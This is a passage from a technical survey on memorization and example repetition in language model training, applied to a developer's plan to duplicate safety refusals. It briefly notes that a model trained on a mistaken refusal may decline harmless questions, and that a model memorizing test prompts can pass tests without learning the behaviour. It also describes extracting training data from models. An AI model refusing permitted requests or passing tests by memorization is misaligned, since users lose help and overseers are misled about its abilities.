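*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, describes later theoretical work that reached a similar conclusion using information theory. Some practical evidence also comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect a model and so prevents the model from memorizing individual answers. Feldman cites an experiment in which such training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, but on handwritten digits only from 99.2% to 98%. Private training has other disadvantages, so the loss of memorization may not explain all of the difference.

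For rare safety cases, the argument implies that developers should be cautious about removing odd examples, such as the only refusal about forged prescriptions, and about using training methods that prevent memorization. But a model that memorizes one-off examples will also memorize mistakes. If the only example about a certain medicine is an annotator's mistaken refusal, refusing is still the best guess from the data, and the model may decline harmless questions about it.

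The argument doesn't show that copying helps. Twenty-five copies of the forged-prescription refusal still provide only one observation of that kind of request. Copies may help the model learn the right answer, but once it has, Feldman's theorem gives no reason to add more. The benefit also depends on the model applying the answer to other requests of the same kind. A model that ties the refusal to the exact wording of one prompt gets the training example right but does no better on new requests.

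The argument also applies only when the model can't infer the answer from its other data. A pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about forgery and prescriptions, so it may be able to infer the right response from refusals about forged passports, without memorizing the example.

### Recovering fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data

Most extraction research has dealt with pretraining text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied later training stages in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using models whose developers had published their training data. They had the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, generate text in the style of its fine-tuning data, then searched the 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

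Many of the generated texts were training examples with trivial changes, though almost none counted as copies by character similarity. One multiple-choice arithmetic question had essentially the same problem, working and correct answer as a training example, but most of its wrong options were different. Its character similarity was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

Barbero and colleagues therefore compared meanings, using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The arithmetic question scored 0.986 for similarity, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that character matching would have missed at least 90% of what they could recover. This matters for refusals too, because a model could reproduce the substance of a confidential conversation but change enough words that an exact-match test would miss it.

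Matching by meaning can overcount memorization, because a model that had only learned what arithmetic questions look like might produce something close to one of 939,000 examples by chance. Ruling this out would require a control such as the GPT-2 comparison, for example measuring how often the generated texts match similar examples that were not in the training data. The factor of ten suggests that exact matching misses a lot, but its size depends on a threshold the researchers chose by hand.

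The recovered examples were good enough to train on. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 930,000 of them, after some filtering, did as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data. It did worse only at following detailed instructions, scoring 0.50 compared with the other model's 0.66.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered data used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, repeated some of its training questions word for word. This was unexpected because reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers and does not directly train it to predict the questions. Yet the probability the model assigned to some questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion before this training to about 1 in 100,000 after it, and the researchers do not know why.

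The researchers noticed that the model seemed more likely to reproduce examples that appeared often, such as variants of one reasoning problem, and examples that resembled its earlier training data. They did not vary how many times the model saw each example while holding everything else fixed, as Hubble did for pretraining, so these results don't isolate the effect of repetition. It is still an open question how many epochs of fine-tuning make an example recoverable.

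### The document about Claude's character

In a well-known case of recovered training text, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, to produce a document of about 14,000 tokens describing Claude's values and intended character (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). Weiss at first thought the model might have made it up, but ten regenerations of one response were identical except for a missing parenthetical remark, which suggested that the model was reciting something.

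Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. In a statement quoted by Willison, she said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

This shows that a widely used commercial model could reproduce a training document far longer than the passages in the standard tests. It doesn't show how much repetition that takes, because Askell did not say how many times Claude was trained on the document or whether it was also trained on summaries or other texts about it. Reciting the principles also doesn't show that the model acts on them.

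### When recitation does harm

Whether recitation matters depends on the text. Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorized text: text that nobody wants a model to reveal, such as phone numbers; harmless common phrases; and text that users may want word for word, such as a public figure's famous remark. They count all three as memorization in their measurements, as most researchers do, so a high extraction rate is a reason to check what the model is reciting before deciding whether there is a problem.

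Whether reciting a text reveals private information can also change over time. When Weiss extracted the Claude document, Anthropic had not published it, so the recitation revealed internal material. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the full document in January 2026, by then more than 35,000 tokens long, under a license that lets anyone use it freely. Reciting the published version reveals nothing private and may help users check what the company trained the model to do.

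The replies in the 200 refusals are mostly harmless if the model recites them, but the prompts are riskier. If they came from real conversations, they may contain names, medical details or the dangerous information someone was asking about. Fine-tuning normally leaves prompts out of the loss, but the reinforcement learning result suggests that the model can still memorize them. Memorizing test prompts is also a problem, because the model can then pass the test without having learned the behavior.

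Removing private details before duplicating training examples is safer than trying to erase them from the model later. Wei and colleagues tested three methods for making a trained model forget selected texts, and all three also damaged its memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep. A developer who replaces real names and details with invented ones can repeat examples of refusals without exposing anyone. The replacements should vary, because otherwise the model may learn to associate refusing with a particular invented name.

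## Cases where repetition produces general skill

In some experiments, models trained many times on a small set of examples did better on new problems than models trained once on a larger set. The clearest result for language models is the fine-tuning experiment in which 32 passes over 1,600 reasoning examples beat one pass over 51,200. Whether the developer can expect a similar benefit from 25 copies of each refusal depends on why the repetition worked.

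### Fewer reasoning examples, more passes

Kopiczko and colleagues started with pretrained models that had no instruction training. They trained them on questions about mathematics, code and general topics, each with a worked answer of up to 10,000 tokens. They used sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and trained a new model for each combination of set size and number of epochs, with one example per update. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which each have 30 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests for runs of 51,200 updates.

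| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training for eight epochs instead of one at least doubled every model's accuracy, even with one-eighth as many examples. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for one epoch, which gave single-epoch training an advantage. They ran each setting once, so the small differences between Olmo's scores from 16 epochs onward mean little.

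The gains ended when a model had nearly memorized its training answers. Olmo correctly predicted 98% of the training tokens after 16 epochs, and its test accuracy did not rise after that. How much a model memorized depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the number of examples. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest adding epochs until accuracy on the training tokens stops rising.

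For Qwen3-4B, that rule would have stopped training too late. The model's best score came at eight epochs, when it predicted 96% of the training tokens. At 16 epochs it predicted 99.9% of them, and its test accuracy had fallen three points. The runs with more epochs also had fewer unique examples, so the table can't show whether extra repeats or lost variety caused the decline.

Adding new examples still helped when they were of high quality. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by a model with either 8 billion or 0.6 billion parameters. Going from 400 to 1,600 of the larger model's solutions raised Olmo's accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. The same increase in the smaller model's solutions had almost no effect (20.6% to 20.8%). Training on the larger sets also took four times as many updates, but the extra updates alone can't explain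 the improvement, since they barely helped when the solutions came from the smaller model.

Whether a solution reached the right answer mattered much less. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo on 400 of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct solutions and another on 400 of its wrong ones, each for 16 epochs. The copy trained on wrong solutions scored higher on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may make them more useful to learn from. A long solution with a wrong final answer can also consist mostly of sound steps.

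### How much of the gain is learning to finish

A model that doesn't finish reasoning within the token limit gives no final answer and is marked wrong. After one epoch, Olmo finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, which was three times the length of the longest training example. After 32 epochs, it finished about 89%. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning must therefore come from finishing more answers.

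For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues report results that make it possible to separate the two. They had Olmo answer 198 questions four times each.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

The overall scores here are somewhat higher than in the paper's main results, which give 11.5% after one epoch and 34.0% after 16. Accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. If it had stayed at exactly 43%, the increase in finished answers would have raised the overall score to 42%, slightly more than the model achieved, so the higher finishing rate is enough to account for the whole gain on this test.

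Steady accuracy on finished answers doesn't prove that the reasoning stayed the same. The questions a model finishes after one epoch are probably the easier ones, so maintaining accuracy while finishing harder ones may require better reasoning. Between one epoch and 16, finished answers rose by 537 and correct answers by 212, which is 39% of the increase in finished answers. Guessing among four options would have produced about 25%.

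The competition problems seem to follow a different pattern. If the single-pass model finished 24% of its answers across the three tests and 31% on GPQA, it finished only about 21% on the two AIME tests. Its accuracy there averaged 20%, so nearly every answer it finished was correct. After 16 epochs, accuracy had doubled to about 41%. Guessing a number between 0 and 999 almost never works, so the additional correct answers came from successful reasoning on problems that the single-pass model had mostly left unfinished. The single-pass model may also have found some of those answers within its 30,000 tokens without stating them as final. Cutting off its unfinished attempts and asking for an answer would show how often this happened.

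The comparison of teachers suggests that the models learned more than how to finish a solution. The weak and strong teachers both wrote solutions that finish, but additional solutions helped only when the strong teacher wrote them. Learning to finish probably accounts for most of the gain from repetition on GPQA and an unknown part of the gain on mathematics.

### Why company tasks gained little from extra passes

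O'Neill and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, training for about two epochs and putting any further effort into fresh examples. Their models did the four company tasks about as well after eight epochs as after two, but many got worse at following instructions in general. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a support task scored 0.73 on a general instruction-following test after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Models of that size scored 0.78 before this training.

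Scores on the instruction-following test fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, training method and task. Neither training only a small set of added parameters nor using larger datasets prevented the decline. In 10 of 12 comparisons with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, the score was lower after four epochs than after one, by an average of 0.15. The scores for these larger runs come from only 50 examples per task, too few to detect a small benefit from the extra epochs.

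The two groups' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained only | Already good at following instructions |
| Training data | Long reasoning on many subjects | One company task at a time |
| Effect of adding epochs | Fewer unique examples, same number of updates | Same 5,000 examples, more updates |
| Test of the trained skill | New mathematics and science problems | Automated judge for the same task |
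| Test for harm | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | General instruction following |

The most important difference is probably how much the models still had to learn after one or two passes. The company models already did their tasks well by then, so more passes had little to improve. The reasoning models still left three-quarters of their answers unfinished after one pass over 51,200 examples.

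The company models could also lose more instruction-following ability, since a model that starts at 0.78 on instruction following has further to fall than a pretrained model with no instruction training to forget. Kopiczko and colleagues tested for lost knowledge and found that repeating 200 examples did less damage than the same number of updates on new ones. But their test compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, so a model could do well on it and still ignore a request to answer in two sentences. More passes might therefore improve a model's reasoning while weakening its instruction following, and neither group ran both tests on the same model.

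O'Neill and colleagues' eight-epoch runs also had eight times as many updates as their one-epoch runs, so longer training may have caused some of the damage. Their evidence that fresh examples beat repeats, given an equal number of showings, rests on held-out loss. In both groups' experiments, held-out loss was a poor predictor of performance when the number of epochs changed. When O'Neill and colleagues changed only the learning rate and batch size, it was a better predictor, and models with lower loss generally did the task better.

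### One problem, more than a million attempts

Reinforcement learning allows much more repetition of a single example, because the model writes a new answer each time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single mathematics problem. They copied it 128 times to fill a batch and had the model write eight answers to each copy, so every training step used 1,024 answers.

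One of the problems is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, could usually complete the earlier steps but gave varying values for the root.

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then compares each attempt with the others in its group of eight:

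advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns from differences between its own attempts, and a single problem can provide useful training as long as some attempts succeed and others fail.

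Training on the best single problem, a geometry question, raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with the larger set. The researchers saved each model at regular intervals and reported the version that did best on the tests, so all the trained models' scores are probably a little too high. Training on the geometry problem also raised accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%.

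The model learned to solve its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for hundreds of steps more. Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million attempts. By the end, the model's answers to the training problem surrounded the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

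A large part of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained the same model for 20 steps with no reward, only a term in the loss that encourages varied output. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 63.4%, a gain nearly three-quarters as large as that from the best single problem. Averaged over the six tests, the gain was about two-fifths as large. One reason may be that the untrained model often fails to give a usable answer. On one test problem shown in the paper, it copied the question, repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. The researchers attribute much of the improvement from some single problems, and from the full training set, to fixing the form of the answers. They say the sail problem also brought gains beyond this.

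The stored answer still had some effect. When the researchers changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, rewarding the model for a wrong answer it could learn to give, accuracy on MATH500 reached only 57.0%, which is lower than with no reward.

### One example works where the ability already exists

Most of these results came from Qwen models on mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on a single example also works for other models and subjects. It compared training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one mathematics problem or one logic puzzle with training them on a full dataset. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, SynLogic (a collection of logic puzzles), and the "Operation" part of KOR-Bench (a reasoning test).

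| Test | Model | Before training | One selected example | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| MATH500 | Llama | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Operation | Qwen | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Operation | Llama | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| SynLogic | Qwen | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| SynLogic | Llama | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

On SynLogic, both models improved greatly when trained on the full dataset but not at all when trained on one example. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the model could already do each task. They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. In their results, training on one example helped substantially only on tasks where pass@k was already high.

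This supports elicitation as an explanation. Elicitation means that training makes a model more reliably use an ability it already has, without adding a new one. The logic puzzle selected for Operation was one that the models never solved in the attempts sampled before training. Training on it still raised Qwen's Operation score by 42 points, and it is hard to see how an unsolved puzzle could have taught Qwen a new skill. Training on the full puzzle set with rewards for wrong answers also raised Qwen's Operation score, from 27.2% to 60.8%.

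The unsolved puzzle also makes the SynLogic comparison less fair, because the advantage is zero as long as every attempt fails. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen had solved in one and five of 16 attempts. The two models, trained on one puzzle each, soon solved it reliably and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But neither model could complete any Operation questions this way, and both improved on those questions. Leaked questions may inflate the mathematics results but can't explain all of the improvement.

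The boundary between having an ability and lacking it is less clear than the explanation suggests. Llama already solved 32.5% of MATH500, not far below Qwen's 40.8%, but Wu and colleagues classify Llama as poorly matched to mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that training on one problem raised a smaller Llama model's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, more than training on their full set did. Pass@k helps predict where one example might work, but there is no known value above which one example reliably works.

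### Repetition in models trained from scratch

Charton and Kempe trained small transformers, with 22 to 35 million parameters, from random initialization. These models started with no abilities, so elicitation can't explain their improvements. On the task of multiplying two numbers and giving the remainder after division, they also tried repeating the whole training set. The table compares models that each trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, drawn from sets of different sizes.

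| Different examples | Average showings of each | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 120 | 4% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 60% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5% | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | About 1 | 3% | 0 of 30 |

Only models with mid-sized training sets learned the task. Those with smaller sets overfit, and those with larger sets did not learn it. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of the 19 models with the 100-million set reached 99% accuracy. These models had seen each example about 20 times, which is within the range that worked in the shorter runs. None of the models trained only on new examples learned the task.

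Repetition improved models on a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which they could already partly learn without it. Charton and Kempe counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could identify. After about a billion training examples, counting repeats, models that reused a set of 25 million examples identified 62 divisors, while models that always got new examples identified 27.

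Results on a third task, finding the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, are weaker evidence. Four of the 30 models trained with repeated examples reached 99% accuracy, but none of the five trained only on new examples did. If the true success rate were the same for both groups, all five models trained only on new examples would still fail about half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because earlier work by Charton found that models this shallow could not learn the task from new examples.

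Two-set training, Charton and Kempe's term for mixing repeated and new examples, worked for multiplication and also helped with divisors. A quarter of the examples came from a fixed set of 50,000, so the models saw each of those about 3,000 times. They identified 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for models that saw only new examples. The same arrangement harmed language models when 10% of their text came from a repeated pool.

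The choice of examples to repeat made little difference. Sets selected for easy or unusual problems generally did no better than random ones. Replacing the repeated examples with others after every 10 to 100 showings also had no effect, so the models didn't need to see the same ones for the whole run. But the models failed to learn when each batch contained only repeated examples or only new ones.

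### How repeats can speed up attention

One possible explanation is that repetition helps a network develop the internal mechanism a task requires. *The emergence of sparse attention* analyzes this mathematically for a task in which the model reads T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and only one token determines the answer. The model has to learn which token to attend to and how to convert it into the answer.

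At the start, the model spreads its attention evenly over all T tokens, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it. The conversion improves slowly because most of what reaches it is noise. Until the conversion is partly correct, attending to the relevant token doesn't improve the answer, so training doesn't favor it. The loss therefore hardly changes for a long time. Once the conversion improves slightly, more attention to the relevant token lowers the loss, and the extra attention makes the conversion easier to learn. Each improvement speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly.

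Now suppose that in a share p of the examples, the relevant token is always the same one. The length of the initial plateau is then roughly proportional to

T × √d ÷ √(p² × d + (1 − p)²)

If d is 64 and a quarter of the examples use the repeated token, the last square root is about 2.1, so the plateau is less than half as long. The model can quickly learn the one conversion it needs to answer all the repeated examples. This makes it useful to attend to the right position, which then helps the model learn the conversion for every other token.

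The same effect appeared in ordinary transformers. In one task, the model reads a list of paired symbols followed by one symbol from the list, and has to give that symbol's partner. It can do this with an induction head, the copying mechanism that heavy repetition damaged in larger language models. Asking about two of the symbols more often than the others made the ability appear about twice as fast. Repeating the relevant pair within a list made it appear about four times as fast. Both speed-ups also held on test lists without repetition.

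However, the advantage was temporary. In the mathematical model, repetition shortens the plateau but slows later learning, because the less common tokens get less training. In transformers, too much repetition also led to shortcuts that fail on new data. For example, when the symbol in question appears several times in a list, a model can often do well enough by choosing its most frequent partner. These results favor repeating examples early and then returning to more varied data, as the Cooldown schedule does for small languages.

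It is less certain that the same process explains Charton and Kempe's results. The formula describes one repeated token, while they spread the repetition over 50,000 random examples, which may not give the model a similarly easy starting point. The process also doesn't obviously explain why repeated and new examples had to share batches, since separate batches would provide both within a few updates. It does fit the long plateaus and sudden improvements in the multiplication task, but other explanations would too.

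### What this implies for refusals

Repeating refusals in fine-tuning is unlikely to help a language model find a circuit (an internal mechanism such as an induction head) sooner, because by that stage the model has already developed attention patterns for copying and for relating one part of a text to another. The explanation is more relevant to pretraining, where a model is still forming these patterns, but even there the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks.

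Learning a format also helps less with refusals than with reasoning. An answer of thousands of tokens can end without reaching a conclusion, which rarely happens in a refusal of 40 tokens. Repetition could teach the model to refuse in the developer's preferred style, such as a brief explanation followed by a safer suggestion, but it could also teach the model to respond that way to harmless requests. A higher score on refusal style would not show that the model had become better at recognizing dangerous requests.

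Elicitation is a more promising explanation, because a model that has read widely and learned to chat can often recognize a dangerous request before this training. This may be why training repeatedly on a single refusal can restore safety behavior that other fine-tuning has weakened. But the evidence that elicitation depends on existing ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning. Kopiczko and colleagues propose elicitation as an explanation for their SFT results, but they did not test a skill that their models lacked.

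Training can also elicit knowledge that the model learned through repetition. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, a model learned invented facts by rote, which it can't have known from pretraining. A little training in ordinary English then made many more of those facts usable. Rewording the facts from the start can also make them usable. A refusal policy is harder to store through repetition than a fact, because the model also has to decide which new requests the policy covers.

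Before training on copied refusals, the developer can check whether the model ever refuses by sampling 16 answers to each held-out dangerous request and counting the refusals. If the model refuses twice in 16 attempts, it has some ability to refuse that training could make more reliable. The same check should cover the case where the model works alone and finds a dangerous instruction in the ninth document it reads. If it never refuses there but sometimes refuses the same instruction in a chat, the developer has more reason to write examples of refusing while working alone than to add copies of the chat refusals.

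## Repeating one wording compared with writing many versions

Instead of copying the 200 refusals or paying annotators to write thousands of new ones, the developer could have a language model rewrite each refusal 25 times. The training set would contain as many refusals as it would with copying, but each would be worded differently. Most of the evidence on whether rewriting works better than copying comes from experiments with facts, which are easier to test than refusals.

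### Why identical copies tie a fact to its wording

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". If every copy is this exact sentence, the same words always come before "melts", and the model can learn to predict it from any of them, including "metal" and "that". If the wording changes each time, the name "Zorvathine" is the only reliable cue.

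A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model predicts the answer by adding up evidence from the name and four other words, and each showing strengthens the link from every word present by the same amount. After ten copies of one sentence, all five links are equally strong, so the name supplies 1/5, or 20%, of the evidence, and extra copies would not change that share. If the model is instead trained once on each of ten wordings that share only the name, the name's link is ten times as strong as any other, and the name supplies 10/(10 + 4), or 71%, of the evidence. A question in new words contains the name but perhaps none of the other four words, so the model trained on ten wordings retains a much larger share of its evidence.

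Real models combine words in more complicated ways, but the same reasoning applies. Learning a link from the name to the property lowers the loss on all ten wordings, while memorizing a phrase lowers it on only one. The table shows what to expect from a pretrained model after ten examples with the same wording and after ten with different wordings.

| Question | Ten copies of one sentence | Ten wordings, once each |
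|---|---|---|
| Complete the training sentence | Yes, word for word | Probably, perhaps in other words |
| What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? | Yes | Yes |
| How would you make solid Zorvathine liquid? | Often repeats the fact without answering | More likely to answer "cool it" |
| Would a Zorvathine cup stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | Often repeats the fact without answering | More likely to answer "no" |
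| Which metal melts when it gets cold? | Probably not | Only if some wordings put the name last |

The last question is hard because a model that reads left to right never has to predict the name from the property if the name always comes first.

The middle rows follow the results of O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each fact, they trained on either one statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Lenient grading accepted any answer that stated the fact, while strict grading required an answer to the question. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often recited a fact they could not use. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

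Extending the repeated training to 192 updates did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Some of the varied examples resembled those questions, which could have given the varied training an unfair advantage, so the researchers also tried 24 varied prompts that asked only for the fact itself. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on practice at applying the fact.

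Training on repeated statements also damaged what the models had learned before. When O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if all the training used repeated statements, and 46% if it all used varied examples. A further experiment showed that the later training caused the difference. Strict accuracy on an earlier fact was 8 to 9% when the next ten facts were taught with repeated statements and 44 to 48% when they were taught with varied examples. Whether the earlier fact itself had been taught with repeated statements or varied examples made no clear difference.

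When a model trained on repeated statements forgot a fact and failed every question about it, it still typically kept 69% of the increase in the original statement's probability from training. Training on one fact at a time is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning, which mixes many examples, but the result suggests that repeating refusals many times could make other recently learned material harder for the model to use.

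### Where a model stores a repeated fact

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside models to find out why the models could recite facts but not use them. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. The table gives accuracy on questions about the other half.

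| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled in each | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person memorized the text almost perfectly. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes over the biographies did not make the facts usable for answering questions. The models did best on the birth date, which always came right after the name.

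Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state partway through a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone born on a certain date who studied a certain subject at a certain university worked for Meta. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. With five shuffled and reworded biographies per person, the classifier was almost always correct before the text had stated any of the six facts.

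Not every fact needed rewriting. In another run, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this group. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia text did not have this effect, so the varied text had to resemble the biographies it was meant to help with. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked. Each person had only one biography, but the model reached 86.6% accuracy on the other half.

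These models were trained only on biographies. A commercial model has already been trained on text about many real people in many wordings, so it may need fewer rewordings of a new fact to connect it to a name. This could explain why repeating one wording does less harm in experiments with pretrained models.

### Copies and paraphrases in larger models

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found a much smaller difference. They resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They trained it on each passage ten times, 100 updates apart, using either identical copies or paraphrases. They tracked the probability the model assigned to key phrases in an exact sentence from the passage, in a reworded version, and in a new sentence that required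 combining several statements.

Copies raised the probability more at first on all three tests, but the model forgot them faster. About 1,100 updates after the last showing, the gains from copies and paraphrases were about the same. Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting with the formula

share of the gain lost between updates t₁ and t₂ = a × log(t₂/t₁)

where the logarithm is to base 10 and t counts updates since the gain peaked. If a is 0.25, the model loses 75% of its gain between update 1 and update 1,000. If a is 0.21, it loses 63%. The table gives a for a model partway through pretraining and for one near the end.

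| Test sentence | Copies, after 500 billion tokens | Paraphrases, after 500 billion | Copies, after 1.5 trillion | Paraphrases, after 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combined | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Partway through pretraining, the model forgot paraphrases more slowly than copies, but near the end paraphrases had no advantage on reworded sentences and did worse on combined ones. Their advantage also disappeared when the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128 at the 500-billion-token point. The constants were then 0.31, 0.29 and 0.26 for copies and 0.31, 0.32 and 0.26 for paraphrases. Fine-tuning usually comes late and uses small batches, so the slower forgetting of paraphrases may not carry over to it. The experiment measured probabilities, though, and the models that O'Neill, Kirkby and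 colleagues studied could assign a high probability to a fact without being able to use it.

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a comparison on a much larger model, an early version of Kimi K2, which is a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The team trained it on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76% accuracy, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over ten different rewritten versions gave 28.94%.

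About 70% of the improvement came with a single rewrite repeated ten times, although people often cite this result as evidence for variety. The rewrite may have helped by stating facts more directly and, if the model had read the original articles earlier in pretraining, by giving it a second wording. Replacing the one repeated rewrite with ten different ones added only 1.55 points, and the report gives no margin of error. For its full training run, the team rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

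*FictionalQA*, the dataset of invented events, tests the effect of varying the document style. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote about each event as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts during training hardly changed how much the models improved at answering questions, so four styles appear to have been about as useful as five.

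The models learned least from the structured outlines. They memorized most of them, and their loss on held-out outlines began to rise almost immediately. This fits the idea that one fixed form encourages memorization, although the outlines also repeated more often. In trial runs where invented material made up half or all of the training data instead of 5%, the models seemed to memorize the documents without ever learning anything that carried over to others.

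### New wording, new context and new cases

When training a behavior, a developer can vary more than the phrasing. Suppose one of the refusals is to a person in a chat who asks for help forging a prescription.

| What changes | Example | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The same request in slang or inside a story | The phrasing does not matter |
| New context | The same request in a file the model finds while working alone | The setting does not matter |
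| New case | A request to falsify a safety inspection, or a harmless question about reading a prescription | Where the rule applies and where it stops |

A rewriting program normally changes only the wording, so 5,000 rewritten chat refusals, like 5,000 copies, do not show the model whether a dangerous instruction matters when it appears in a file. The ordinary chats in the training data teach the model not to refuse every chat, but they do not fill this gap either.

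A model may learn to ignore parts of a prompt that never vary during training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports this for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes. The training prompts always gave the four moves the same names, and when a test prompt renamed them, the model kept using the old names. Training with randomly chosen names in every example greatly improved performance on new names.

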